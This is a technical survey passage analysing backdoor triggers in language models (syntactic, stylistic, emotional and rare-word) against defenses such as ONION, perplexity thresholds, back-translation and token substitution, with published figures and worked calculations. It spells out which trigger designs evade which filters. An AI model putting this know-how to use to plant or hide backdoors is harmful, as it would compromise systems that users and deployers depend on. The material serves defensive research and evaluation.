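A trigger's fluency is separate from how widely it is spread across a sentence. A clumsy paraphrase spreads the trigger over a sentence that reads badly, while "I watched this movie" is fluent but sits in one place. Spread matters most against ONION, and fluency against a perplexity threshold. The evidence for spread is much stronger than the evidence for fluency.

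### A worked example

A word's surprise, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise, so ten words at 4 nats each have a perplexity of e⁴, or about 54.6.

Inserting one odd word at 12 nats raises the average to 52/11, or 4.73 nats, and the perplexity to about 113. Deleting the odd word returns the perplexity to 54.6, so its ONION score is about 58. Deleting one of the ordinary words raises the perplexity to about 121, so that word's score is about −9.

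A restyled sentence might have ten words at 4.2 nats each. Its perplexity is 66.7, slightly above that of the plain sentence. Deleting any one word leaves the average unchanged, so the perplexity stays at 66.7 and an outlier-word filter scores every word zero.

In general, if a text of N words has an average surprise of m, deleting a word with surprise s changes the average to m − (s − m)/(N − 1). The ONION score of that word is then

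f = PPL · [1 − exp(−(s − m)/(N − 1))].

A word gets a positive score only if it is more surprising than average. Its score shrinks as the text gets longer, as does its effect on the perplexity of the whole text. Among 99 ordinary words, the same 12-nat word scores only about 4.5, so long texts need a lower threshold.

This example assumes for simplicity that deleting a word does not change the probabilities of its neighbors. In real text, removing "cf" usually makes the next word easier to predict, which raises the score of "cf" further. Removing a word from a fluent sentence usually makes the next word harder to predict, which pushes the removed word's score below zero. The example therefore understates the difference between these two cases.

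However, the simplification gives the wrong answer for a fixed phrase. Suppose the attacker adds a four-word phrase to the ten ordinary words. The phrase's first word has 9 nats of surprise because it changes the subject, and the other three have 3 nats each, so the perplexity is 63.0. Under the simplification, deleting the first word leaves the surprise of the other words unchanged and lowers the perplexity to 43.3, so ONION might well catch the phrase. But after the deletion, the second word is the one that changes the subject. If its surprise rises to 9 nats, the perplexity rises to 68.8 and ONION leaves the first word in the text.

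A style can also affect words less evenly than the example assumes. With nine words at 4 nats and one archaic word at 10, the perplexity is 99.5, and the archaic word scores about 45. A filter that rejects the whole input would stop this sentence, but one that only deletes the word would pass on the other nine, which may carry enough of the style to activate the backdoor.

### ONION against sentence structure

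Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets and three versions of the victim model. Hou and colleagues later repeated the test on three larger models, Qwen2 (72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). For each study, the table gives the average loss of attack success over the nine combinations of dataset and model, calculated from the published results, with the largest loss in brackets. All losses are in percentage points.

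| Trigger | Qi and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 49.1 (64.6) | 52.7 (67.5) |
| Fixed sentence | 34.0 (63.4) | 41.6 (63.3) |
| Sentence structure | 1.2 (5.2) | 6.4 (12.4) |
| Structure plus subjunctive | not tested | 2.2 (5.4) |

In the 2021 tests, the structural trigger still had a success rate of 94.31% after its largest drop. Qi and colleagues write that each inserted trigger lost more than 40 points on average, but their results show an average loss of 34.0 points for the fixed sentence.

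The structural trigger is hard to delete partly because the sentence's grammar depends on the trigger's one essential word. Removing "when" from "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" would break the template, but it would also leave two main clauses joined by a comma, which is less predictable English. The filter therefore gives a low suspicion score to the word whose removal would do the most to disable the trigger.

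The structural trigger probably lost more of its success on the newer models because the filter was stricter. ONION edits the text before the model reads it, so the model's size does not affect which words ONION deletes. For models with the structural backdoor, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points in the 2021 tests, but by 3.6 points on average and 6.0 at worst in the tests by Hou and colleagues, which suggests that their version of ONION deleted more words of every kind. If so, the extra strictness removed some of the attack's success but also made the models considerably less accurate for ordinary users.

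ONION's effect on fixed-sentence triggers varies much more, and the wording seems to matter. Qi and colleagues added "I watched this movie" to film reviews and the proverb "no cross, no crown" to social media posts and news items. ONION cut the film sentence's success by 12 to 19 points and the proverb's by 25 to 63. Hou and colleagues used the proverb on all three datasets, and its success fell by about 27 points on film reviews and 63 on news. The dataset clearly makes a difference, but even on film reviews the proverb lost more than the film sentence did. The two studies attacked different models, so the comparison is not exact. A phrase that suits its surroundings appears to be harder for ONION to remove.

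### ONION against style

Wei and colleagues used ONION to flag whole inputs instead of cleaning them, and estimated the threshold from ordinary text. They tried two scoring models, Mistral and LLaMA-3.1, on Alpaca instructions and on support tickets. The table shows the percentage of inputs flagged.

| Input | Alpaca, Mistral | Alpaca, LLaMA-3.1 | Tickets, Mistral | Tickets, LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
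| Ordinary text | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Rare word "cf" | 83.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Informal | 11.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Poetry | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Shakespeare | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Legal | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Structure | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bible | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

ONION flagged biblical text less often than ordinary text, even though biblical style uses words such as "betwixt". Ordinary messages contain typing errors, product names and other oddities, and a language model that rewrites a message probably removes some of them. Surrounding archaic words also make each archaic word easier to predict. Someone reading a support ticket would easily notice the biblical style, but ONION measures only how well each word fits its context.

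The fixed sentence passed at least 90% of the time, so style did only slightly better in this test. In the published example, the attacker adds the sentence at the end of the request, where it does not interrupt anything. The random insertion in the 2021 experiments is easier for ONION to detect.

LLaMA-3.1 both wrote and scored the styled text, so it may assign that text unusually low perplexity. The Alpaca results fit this, since Mistral flagged more of the informal, poetic and Shakespearean instructions than LLaMA-3.1 did. On the tickets, the two models differ by about one percentage point at most, and Mistral flagged no more than 2.5% of any style. Using the same model to write and score the text therefore does not explain the main result.

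### ONION against emotional tone

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* sets ONION's threshold so that it falsely flags about 5% of ordinary inputs. For comparison, the paper also tests a fixed phrase, "Current year: 2024", at the start of the input and a pair of ordinary words, "instantly" and "frankly", at random positions. The figures are the percentages of inputs flagged.

| Dataset | Ordinary input | Emotional rewrite | Fixed opening phrase | Two inserted words |
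|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 5.30 | 5.70 | 5.26 | 50.52 |
| TREC | 5.80 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 52.40 |
| Alpaca | 4.40 | 3.50 | not reported | 9.67 |

ONION flagged emotional inputs about as often as ordinary ones. On TREC, it flagged only 2.40% of inputs with the dynamic structural trigger. It flagged about half of the news items and questions with the two inserted words, although both words are common. It flagged inputs with the fixed opening phrase no more often than ordinary text, although the phrase is the same in every input. ONION is therefore more likely to flag a common word in the wrong place than a repeated phrase that fits where it appears.

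A low flag rate could mean only that the threshold was too strict, so the study also reports AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than chance. For emotional text, it was 57.4% on AG's News, 49.5% on TREC and 65.0% on Alpaca. For the inserted words, it was 94.1% on AG's News and 92.0% on TREC, but only 56.1% on Alpaca.

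The 65.0% on Alpaca suggests that angry or enthusiastic instructions contain somewhat odder words than neutral ones, but the signal is weak. At the 5% setting, the filter caught fewer emotional inputs than ordinary ones.

When the researchers used ONION to delete words instead, the emotional backdoor still succeeded on 97.10% to 100% of triggered inputs across all models and tasks, which agrees with the flag rates. The results for the two-word trigger are inconsistent. On Alpaca, ONION flagged only 9.67% of inputs with this trigger, yet cleaning them cut the attack's success on Llama 2 from 89.95% to 11.67%. If the filter changes only the inputs it flags, success cannot fall by more than the share flagged. The two tests may have used different thresholds or examined different parts of the input. The size of the gap between the emotional trigger and the two-word trigger is therefore uncertain.

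### What the human test adds

The 2021 human inspection test also supports the claim that the restructured sentences are fluent. Annotators had an F1 of 9.90 on these sentences, well below the score of about 20 they would get by flagging 40 of the 200 sentences at random.

The annotators did badly because they flagged very few sentences. Their F1 for recognizing the ordinary sentences was 89.27, barely above the 88.9 a person would score by calling all 200 sentences ordinary. These scores are consistent with the annotators catching about two of the 40 restructured sentences and wrongly flagging almost none of the others.

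Li and colleagues expect readers to notice the structural trigger because people seldom use that template in film reviews. They did not test this on readers, and the annotators' results are evidence against it. But the annotators' job was difficult because many ordinary entries in SST-2 are fragments. The annotators also judged only whether a sentence was human-written, so a paraphrase that had lost the original's meaning, such as "when you get back, it's over", could pass. The test shows that the structure does not look machine-made among film-review snippets. A support agent who needs to understand a request might react differently to a sentence that makes no sense.

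### Are the triggered texts really fluent?

The 2021 study's perplexity figures favor the structural trigger, but they come only from SST-2, whose sentences are short. Later measurements by other researchers are less favorable. All figures below are average GPT-2 perplexities.

| Dataset and study | Ordinary | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Structure | ChatGPT rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Qi and colleagues | 224.4 | 302.3 | 249.2 | 186.7 | – |
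| SST-2, Li and colleagues | 234.9 | 485.7 | 241.5 | 259.8 | 76.6 |
| SST-2, Hou and colleagues | – | 498.5 | 566.9 | 214.1 | – |
| OLID, Hou and colleagues | – | 412.0 | 459.4 | 306.7 | – |
| AG's News, Li and colleagues | 107.1 | 192.0 | 158.5 | 235.4 | 32.7 |
| AG's News, Hou and colleagues | – | 225.9 | 287.0 | 324.3 | – |
| Amazon reviews, Li and colleagues | 43.4 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 91.8 | 30.0 |
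| Yelp reviews, Li and colleagues | 46.6 | 129.6 | 57.5 | 86.6 | 25.0 |
| IMDB film reviews, Li and colleagues | 30.2 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 64.5 | 23.9 |

Li and colleagues found that text with a structural trigger was less predictable than ordinary text on all five datasets, and less predictable than text containing rare words on three of them. Hou and colleagues got the same ranking on AG's News. Both teams were promoting rival attacks, so they had little reason to optimize the structural one, but their agreement on AG's News makes a chance result unlikely.

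The GPT-2 screening that Qi and colleagues applied to their paraphrases also lowers the 2021 average, because a few bad sentences can raise an average considerably. If 95 paraphrases had a perplexity of 187 and five had a perplexity of 1,500, the average of all 100 would be about 253. That is above the figure for ordinary text, so discarding those five could reverse the comparison.

An attacker can do the same before sending an input, so the low figure is realistic. A sentence that has already passed a GPT-2 screen is also more likely to pass a filter that uses GPT-2. But part of its fluency then comes from the attacker's screening, not from using sentence structure as a trigger. Measuring perplexity with a different model would be a fairer test.

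On AG's News, the structural trigger makes text less fluent than "cf" does, yet ONION lowers its success rate by only a few points, while cutting that of rare-word triggers by about half. A trigger can therefore pass an outlier-word filter without being fluent, as long as no single word accounts for the lack of fluency.

A plain perplexity threshold may therefore do better than ONION against crude structural triggers. On AG's News, the average perplexity of structurally triggered text is more than twice that of ordinary text. None of these studies reports how many such texts a threshold would catch, and this can't be inferred from the averages, because a few very bad paraphrases could produce the gap while most of the others have normal perplexity. Wei and colleagues conclude that a simple perplexity filter would remove most inputs with inserted words or sentences, but they too compare only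 average perplexities and do not run the filter.

Style triggers have become more fluent as the rewriting tools have improved. On 200 news items, Wei and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1's rewrites had much lower perplexity than STRAP's. A perplexity threshold that might have caught some of the older rewrites would be less likely to catch the newer ones.

### Text that is too predictable

Some triggered text is so fluent that its fluency may be suspicious. On Alpaca, requests in BadStyle's Structure style had an average perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for ordinary requests. A filter could reject text with unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high.

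LLaMA-3.1 produced both the rewrites and these scores. A language model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text gets a low perplexity. But the effect also appears when one model writes the text and another scores it. In the table above, GPT-2 scored text from ChatGPT, and the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals on every dataset. Ordinary text had about three times the perplexity of the rewrites on SST-2 and AG's News, but only 1.3 times on the long IMDB reviews.

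Whether a filter could use this difference depends on how much perplexity varies between individual texts, which none of the studies reports. For a rough estimate, suppose the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve for both kinds of request, centered on the two Alpaca averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. A cutoff that catches half of the Structure-style requests would also reject about 12% of ordinary ones. A cutoff that rejects only 5% of ordinary requests would catch about 31% of the triggered ones.

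If one message in 10,000 carries the trigger, the filter that catches half of the triggered messages would reject about 2,500 ordinary messages for each attack it stops. A smaller spread would improve these numbers.

The filter would also miss many of the triggers in this group. Only some of the styles Wei and colleagues tested scored below ordinary text, and the structural paraphrases mostly scored above it. Many of the ordinary messages the filter rejected would be standard requests, form letters and passages copied from a manual. Others would be customer messages polished by a chatbot. These resemble the attacker's rewrites because a language model wrote both.

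## Which triggers survive paraphrase and translation

Unlike perplexity filters and ONION, a rewriting defense can remove a trigger without detecting it, but the trigger survives if the rewriter preserves the feature that carries it. For example, translating "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" into another language and back can change most of the words but keep the "when" clause at the front. If the trigger is that opening clause, reordering the clauses would remove it, but the same change could leave a biblical tone intact. Whether a trigger survives paraphrase therefore depends on both the trigger and the rewriter, and a claim that one survives is of little use unless it specifies both.

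The success rate after rewriting also includes the model's ordinary mistakes. Let s be the share of triggered inputs that keep the feature after rewriting, a the attack's success rate when the feature is there, and e the rate at which the model gives the attacker's output anyway when the feature is gone. Then

success after rewriting = s · a + (1 − s) · e.

If a is 100% and e is 15%, a success rate of 50% means that the trigger survived in about 41% of inputs.

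### Chinese and back

Qi and colleagues tested two rewriters on film reviews from SST-2. Google's translation service turned each review into Chinese and then back into English. SCPN, the same program that creates the structural trigger, recast every sentence into S(NP)(VP)(.), a plain subject and predicate.

The table shows attack success rates on BERT, in percent. The survival columns give s from the formula above, where e is the share of ordinary reviews that each backdoored model misclassified after the same rewriting. These survival estimates are rough because they assume that the errors affect hostile and favorable reviews equally.

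| Trigger | No rewriting | Chinese and back | Estimated survival | Common structure | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 49.94 | 41 | 58.27 | 49 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 53.79 | 45 | 66.37 | 59 |
| Sentence structure | 98.18 | 91.64 | 92 | 61.97 | 53 |

Translation barely affected the structural trigger. Using Chinese may have helped the attacker, because Chinese normally puts a "when" or "if" clause before the main clause, so translation doesn't require moving it. A language that prefers the opposite order might have weakened the trigger more, but the *Hidden Killer* experiments used only Chinese.

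The rare words survived more often than one might expect. A string like "cf" has no Chinese equivalent, so a translation program may copy it. The fixed sentence "I watched this movie" is so simple that it could easily be translated into Chinese and back without changing.

Recasting cut the structural trigger's success rate by 36 points, but the trigger seems to have survived about half the time. This should have been the harder test, since the researchers knew the trigger and chose a rewriter to remove it. A likely reason the trigger survived is that SCPN often fails to follow the template it is given, so many triggered sentences probably kept their opening clause.

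The recasting test also helps answer the earlier question of whether BERT had learned the sentence structure or SCPN's typical wording. The defense ran ordinary reviews through SCPN too. If SCPN's general wording were enough to activate the backdoor, the model would have classified nearly all the hostile reviews as favorable, and clean accuracy would have fallen to around 50%. It fell to 79.28%, compared with 82.02% for a model with no backdoor. SCPN's general wording was therefore not the trigger, although BERT may still have relied on wording that SCPN uses only with the opening-clause template.

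### The ranking changes with newer models

Hou and colleagues repeated both tests on SST-2 with Qwen2-72B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the average attack success rates over the three models, calculated from the published results.

| Trigger | No rewriting | Chinese and back | Common structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.98 | 55.88 | 75.64 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 76.57 | 90.06 |
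| Sentence structure | 86.44 | 54.46 | 66.85 |
| Structure plus subjunctive | 99.54 | 81.22 | 82.14 |

The structural trigger survived translation much better than the fixed sentence in 2021, but much worse here. Translation also removed the structural trigger more effectively than recasting, the method designed to remove it.

The choice of fixed sentence may explain part of the reversal. Hou and colleagues used the proverb "no cross, no crown" on film reviews too. A translator that recognizes a proverb may restore its standard wording, but it can say that someone watched a movie in several equally good ways.

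The rewriters probably differed too. Hou and colleagues report using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 500 examples, to produce both the poisoned text and the test sets "processed for defense". A large language model is more likely than an older translation program to repair clumsy English. Repairing one of SCPN's garbled paraphrases requires changing a lot of it, which may remove its syntactic structure.

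This would also favor Hou and colleagues' own attack, whose sentences already read well. Their Qwen model wrote those sentences, so if it also rewrote them for the defense tests, it probably would have changed their style very little. A test with an independent rewriter would be fairer.

Their attack has another advantage, because it combines two features and may need only one of them. When Hou and colleagues used the subjunctive mood without the opening-clause structure, the attack still succeeded 86.55% to 89.07% of the time on SST-2. They did not test the structure without the subjunctive. If either feature were enough and a rewriter preserved them independently at rates s₁ and s₂, at least one would survive at a rate of

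1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂).

If two features each survived 60% of the time independently, and either could act as the trigger, the trigger would still work 84% of the time. In practice, an "if" clause often contains both features, so their survival is related and the benefit would be smaller.

### German and back

Film-review classifiers have only two possible answers, so attacks on them often succeed by chance. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, avoided this problem by planting backdoors in systems that write text, specifically English-to-German translation models and a dialogue model. When triggered, the translation models wrote a fixed four-word sentence, and the dialogue model gave offensive replies. The structural trigger worked well in translation even with only one poisoned example per hundred clean ones.

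For the defense tests, Sun and colleagues used models trained with one poisoned example for every two clean ones, and translated each input into German and back before the model read it. They scored the outputs with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely an output's word sequences match a reference text. They calculated the attack score against the outputs the attacker wanted, and the normal score against correct outputs.

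| System and trigger | Attack score, before → after | Normal score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (IWSLT), rare word | 100 → 1.8 | 28.31 → 28.2 |
| Translation (IWSLT), structure | 99.86 → 4.4 | 28.43 → 26.7 |
| Translation (WMT), rare word | 99.9 → 2.3 | 27.0 → 26.9 |
| Translation (WMT), structure | 99.8 → 4.4 | 27.0 → 26.8 |
| Dialogue, rare word | 4.13 → 0.59 | 1.25 → 1.27 |
| Dialogue, structure | 3.94 → 0.62 | 1.32 → 1.19 |

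Other results in the study help relate BLEU to the attack's success rate. On the IWSLT dataset, one defense missed 42% of the structural triggers and left an attack score of 39.0, while another missed 8% and left a score of 2.8. A score of 4.4 therefore probably means that the attacker's sentence still appeared in roughly one output in ten. The dialogue scores are low throughout because a remark can have many suitable replies, so the change in score matters more than the score itself. The attack score for dialogue fell by about 85% for both triggers.

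These results are hard to reconcile with the 91.64% in *Hidden Killer*. Grammar alone does not explain the difference, because German can also put a "when" clause first. The WMT sentences were longer than film reviews, and SCPN performs poorly on long text, so the trigger may have been less well formed from the start. A model that must produce an exact sentence may also need a clearer trigger than a classifier choosing between two labels. Separating these causes from the change of language would require running Chinese and German on the same model.

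Results can vary between datasets even with the same rewriter and the same kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues also tested a trigger made of particular synonyms. After German translation, its attack score was 25.0 on IWSLT but only 4.8 on WMT.

They also used paraphrasing to detect triggers. The system answers both the original input and a paraphrase of it, then compares the meanings of the two outputs. A large difference suggests that the paraphrase removed a trigger. For structural triggers, this caught 92% of attacks on IWSLT and 95% on WMT, with false alarms on 6% and 5% of ordinary inputs.

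It worked less well in dialogue, where it caught 83% of the structural attacks and raised false alarms on 15% of ordinary inputs. Sun and colleagues give an example of why. Their dialogue model answered "what 's your name?" with "David" and "what is your name?" with "John". Both questions were harmless, but the answers differ in meaning. A chatbot that varies its replies would cause the same problem.

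### Two rewriters and one emotional trigger

The results for emotional tone show most clearly how much the rewriter matters. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* compares emotional instructions with versions that keep the meaning but not the emotion, using 200 instructions for each of four tones.

| Tone | Emotional version, attack success (%) | Emotion removed, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99.0 | 0 |
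| Cold | 93.0 | 0 |
| Enthusiastic | 96.5 | 0 |
| Humble | 98.0 | 0 |

The rewriting specifically targeted the trigger, so the zeros show what a defender could achieve after guessing that the trigger is emotional, not what a general paraphraser would do. A faithful paraphraser might turn "ALRIGHT, LISTEN HERE!" into "Now pay attention!" and keep the backdoor active.

A company could also normalize the capitals, punctuation and emoji in every message, but the surface-cue test described earlier suggests this would achieve little.

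The same backdoor succeeded 93.1% of the time when inputs passed through one rewriter and never when they passed through another, so calling the trigger "robust to rewriting" or "fragile under rewriting" would be equally misleading.

### Rewriters that add the trigger

A rewriter can also add the trigger to text that did not have it. For example, BGMAttack, described earlier, uses the traces left by ChatGPT's rewording as its trigger. If a company put a ChatGPT paraphraser in front of a model with this backdoor, every ordinary message might arrive with those traces and activate the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues mention another attack, BTB, that uses back-translation in a similar way, which would create the same danger for a company that translates its inputs into another language and back.

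After translation into Chinese and back, BERT with a structural backdoor classified 80.64% of ordinary reviews correctly, 4.5 percentage points less than BERT without a backdoor. Translation may have accidentally created the trigger in some reviews by moving clauses to the front. This explanation is uncertain because the backdoored BERT that had gone through clean fine-tuning showed no such gap.

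The gap is larger for the combined structure and subjunctive trigger. On Llama 3.2 3B, translation reduced clean accuracy by 8.51 points in the model with this backdoor and by 0.54 points in the model without a backdoor. Translation would cause this kind of loss if it rewrote blunt judgments as "if" sentences. Hou and colleagues do not report how many ordinary reviews gained a conditional, though this would be easy to count.

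Zheng and colleagues avoid much of this risk by translating only when an input mixes languages. Their defense picks one of the languages already in the text and translates everything else into it. In the tests described earlier, which also involved translating the training data, this cut the attack's success rate to about a third. Retranslating each part into the language it was already in had no effect, because the order of languages stayed the same.

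### The cost to ordinary users

ONION deletes a few words and lowers accuracy by about one point, while rewriting changes whole messages and can lower accuracy much more. The table shows the accuracy of models without a backdoor on ordinary film reviews.

| Study and model | Rewriter | Accuracy without rewriting (%) | With rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, BERT | Chinese and back | 92.20 | 85.11 |
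| Qi and colleagues, BERT | Common structure | 92.20 | 82.02 |
| Hou and colleagues, Qwen2-72B | Chinese and back | 95.39 | 92.09 |
| Hou and colleagues, Qwen2-72B | Common structure | 95.39 | 93.03 |
| Hou and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese and back | 90.44 | 89.90 |
| Hou and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Common structure | 90.44 | 88.36 |

In the 2021 tests, the backdoored BERT models lost 6 to 12 points. For BERT without a backdoor, translation nearly doubled the error rate, from 7.8% to 14.9%, and recasting more than doubled it. Qi and colleagues call both defenses impractical for this reason.

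The losses in newer tests are much smaller. Except with the combined trigger, no model in Hou and colleagues' tests lost more than 3.74 points. Better rewriting probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the victim models also changed, and a large language model may be less sensitive than BERT to awkward wording.

Even a small loss of accuracy from translation affects all messages, while attacks are rare. Suppose one review in 10,000 carries a trigger. If BERT loses 7.09 points, translating all the reviews would cause about 700 extra mistakes, and a structural attack would still succeed more than 90% of the time. If Qwen2 loses 3.30 points, translation would cause about 330 extra mistakes, and the attack would succeed 64% of the time. A company might accept that tradeoff if a single successful attack were very harmful, but not for sorting film reviews.

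Rewriting may damage instructions less than it damages reviews. In the paired emotion test, the share of good answers fell by at most two percentage points when the instructions were rewritten in a neutral tone, and for one tone it rose slightly. With 200 instructions per tone, two points is only four answers. The automatic measure counted fewer than half of the answers to the original instructions as good, so it may have missed small losses of meaning.

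Selective rewriting reduces accuracy less than rewriting every input. Zheng and colleagues' translation defense lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 94.5% to 93.5% and left question answering essentially unchanged, because it does not alter messages written in a single language. Selective rewriting only works when the defender already has some idea of what the trigger looks like.

### What a modern language model would probably keep

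Most of these figures come from translation programs or from SCPN, which dates from 2018. The main exception is the tests by Hou and colleagues, who apparently used a large language model to rewrite the text. A company today could ask such a model to restate every message in plain, neutral English. The predictions below are based on what the model would have to change to follow that instruction, rather than on measurements.

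| Trigger | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string such as "cf" | Mostly removed | It adds nothing to the meaning |
| Unrelated sentence in a review | Often reworded or dropped | The model may treat it as a digression |
| Opening "when" clause | Uncertain | Either clause order is plain English |
| Biblical or Shakespearean style | Mostly removed | It conflicts with "plain" |
| Hostile or enthusiastic tone | Mostly removed | It conflicts with "neutral" |
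| Legal style | Partly kept | Some legal wording affects the meaning |
| Request laid out in steps | Often kept | The steps are part of the content |
| Name or topic | Kept | Removing it would change the request |

The attack itself provides the strongest support for the prediction about literary styles. Qi and colleagues made biblical text with STRAP, a program whose first step strips out most of a sentence's original style. That step uses a paraphraser based on GPT-2, so it does not require a modern model. A defender could run it without the step that adds the new style.

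Whether paraphrasing removes a style trigger would depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. A language model asked for a faithful paraphrase might preserve a solemn or angry tone as part of the text's meaning. Translation has the same weakness, since a good translator tries to match the tone of the original. A better translation program could therefore be a worse defense against style triggers than a poor one that loses the tone.

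Names and topics are the hardest triggers for any rewriter to remove. A question about Joe Biden's health care plan must still be about him after rewriting, so a backdoor that slants answers about him would be triggered every time. The same goes for "James Bond" in a review of a James Bond film. A rewriter could replace the name with a description, such as "the president elected in 2020", but this would help only if the backdoor responds to the name and not the subject. A vague description would also confuse the model.

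Triggers made from combinations of ordinary words survive some paraphrases, depending on the words. A rewriter would probably delete adverbs inserted at random, such as "instantly" and "frankly", because they make the sentence harder to read. It may keep verbs such as "explain" and "suggest" because they can describe what the user wants. A backdoor that requires those verbs in a set order would fail only if the rewriter replaced or rearranged them.

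A trigger's survival also depends on which text the filter rewrites. A filter that rewrites only the user's text leaves ProAttack's trigger unchanged, because that trigger is in the developer's instruction. Rewriting the full prompt could remove the trigger, but it would also change instructions that the developer had tested carefully.

Even where rewriting a message in a neutral style removes the trigger, it can also remove information the system needs. A support desk may use the anger in a message to decide which customer to answer first, and a sentiment classifier depends on the strength of a reviewer's language. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* warns against defenses that penalize people for writing expressively. A company could limit this loss by giving the original message to the staff or programs that judge tone, and the neutral version to the model that writes the reply, but the rewriting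 would then not protect the models that judge tone.

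## Checks designed for these triggers, and attackers who know the check

Rewriting every message can remove a structural or stylistic trigger, but it also affects ordinary users. Several other defenses leave the message unchanged and examine the model's behavior, its training data or its replies. They differ in how much access they require, and only token substitution is an input filter in the strict sense.

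| Defense | What it works on | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token substitution | Each input | The model's label probabilities and a sample of clean text |
| Template counting | The training data | The training data and a clean sample for comparison |
| Trigger Breaker | The training process | Control over training |
| CUBE | The training data | The training data |
| CleanGen | Each reply, as the model writes it | The model's token probabilities and a clean reference model |

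### Changing the words but not the structure

An ordinary review gets its label from words such as "loving" and "appeal", so replacing them with hostile words should change the label. If a structural trigger determines the label, the same replacement should leave it unchanged. Li, He and colleagues (2024) built a filter on this difference in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*.

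In one example, a backdoored classifier labeled the sentence "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" favorable. The filter changed it to "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain", and the label stayed the same. The new sentence makes no sense, but that doesn't matter because it goes only to the model.

The filter keeps every token that might carry a trigger. These are function words such as "when" and "the", punctuation, non-English words, and any word outside the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary in a clean sample. It replaces the rest with random words of the same part of speech that the model associates with a different label, then classifies the result. It does this ten times and flags the input if the model gives the original label with a probability above 90% in more than eight trials.

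The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs caught for BERT with the opening-clause template from *Hidden Killer*. The false alarm column gives the share of ordinary inputs that token substitution flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Token substitution | False alarms (token substitution) | ONION | RAP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4 | about 13 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
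| AG's News | 96.0 | about 3 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 30.4 |
| DBpedia | 99.3 | about 5 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

RAP and STRIP also alter the input and flag it if the model's output changes unusually little. RAP adds a word at the start, and STRIP makes many altered copies. Neither is designed to preserve the sentence's structure, so they probably break the trigger they are meant to detect, and the output then changes as it would for an ordinary input.

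Li, He and colleagues' method had nearly 100% recall for inserted words and sentences, meaning that it caught almost every triggered input. For structural triggers, recall ranged from 84.5% to 100% across five templates, three datasets and three small classifiers. They nevertheless credit the method with 100% recall.

After flagging inputs, the researchers parsed them and took the most common template as the trigger, which was correct every time. They then wrote new sentences with that template, and the published examples activated the backdoor. For example, the model labeled "If you always waste time, you'll fail the exam" as favorable. These sentences did not come from SCPN, the paraphraser used in the attack, so they are further evidence that BERT had learned the structure, or at least its typical opening words. The researchers do not report how many of their new sentences did not activate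 the backdoor.

### Where token substitution fails

The filter relies on the trigger being in words that contribute little to the meaning. Li, He and colleagues tested this limitation with the style attack and BITE, which poisons text by adding words already associated with the attacker's label. The figures are percentages for BERT.

| Dataset | Style: attack success | Style: caught | BITE: attack success | BITE: caught |
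|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 65.9 | 47.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 |
| AG's News | 85.6 | 78.2 | 91.4 | 58.4 |
| DBpedia | 92.1 | 86.8 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

The researchers point out that their filter can't detect a backdoor that doesn't fire, which explains the low figure for BITE on DBpedia. It does not explain the result on SST-2, where BITE usually worked and the filter caught only one input in seven. The filter probably replaced BITE's trigger words along with the rest, so the label changed as it would for a harmless review.

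The results for style are better than the filter's design would suggest. They also bear on whether a style backdoor responds to a text's overall style or to individual words such as "betwixt". On AG's News, the backdoor usually still activated after the filter replaced the common content words, so the remaining function words, punctuation and rarer words were enough to trigger it. This suggests that the trigger was less spread out than the word "style" implies, though it does not show that one archaic word would be enough.

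Token substitution would be harder to apply to a chatbot, whose reply should change when the subject of the request changes. If the backdoor produces one fixed sentence, it would be suspicious if that sentence appeared again after a complete change of subject. But a filter would need to recognize the repeated sentence in two otherwise different replies, and a backdoor that slants the chatbot's opinions might not repeat any wording.

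### Counting sentence templates

Word filters miss the structural trigger in *Hidden Killer*, but its template is very rare in the original data, so a large number of poisoned examples should change the mix of templates. Li, Yang and colleagues, who developed BGMAttack, checked this by comparing the poisoned training data with 1,000 clean examples. Their measure was cross-entropy. If p(τ) is the share of template τ in the training data and q(τ) its share in the clean sample, the cross-entropy is

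H(p, q) = −Σ p(τ) · log q(τ).

It rises when the training data contains many templates that are rare in the clean sample.

| Dataset | No poisoning | Structural trigger | Back-translation | ChatGPT rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| AG's News | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

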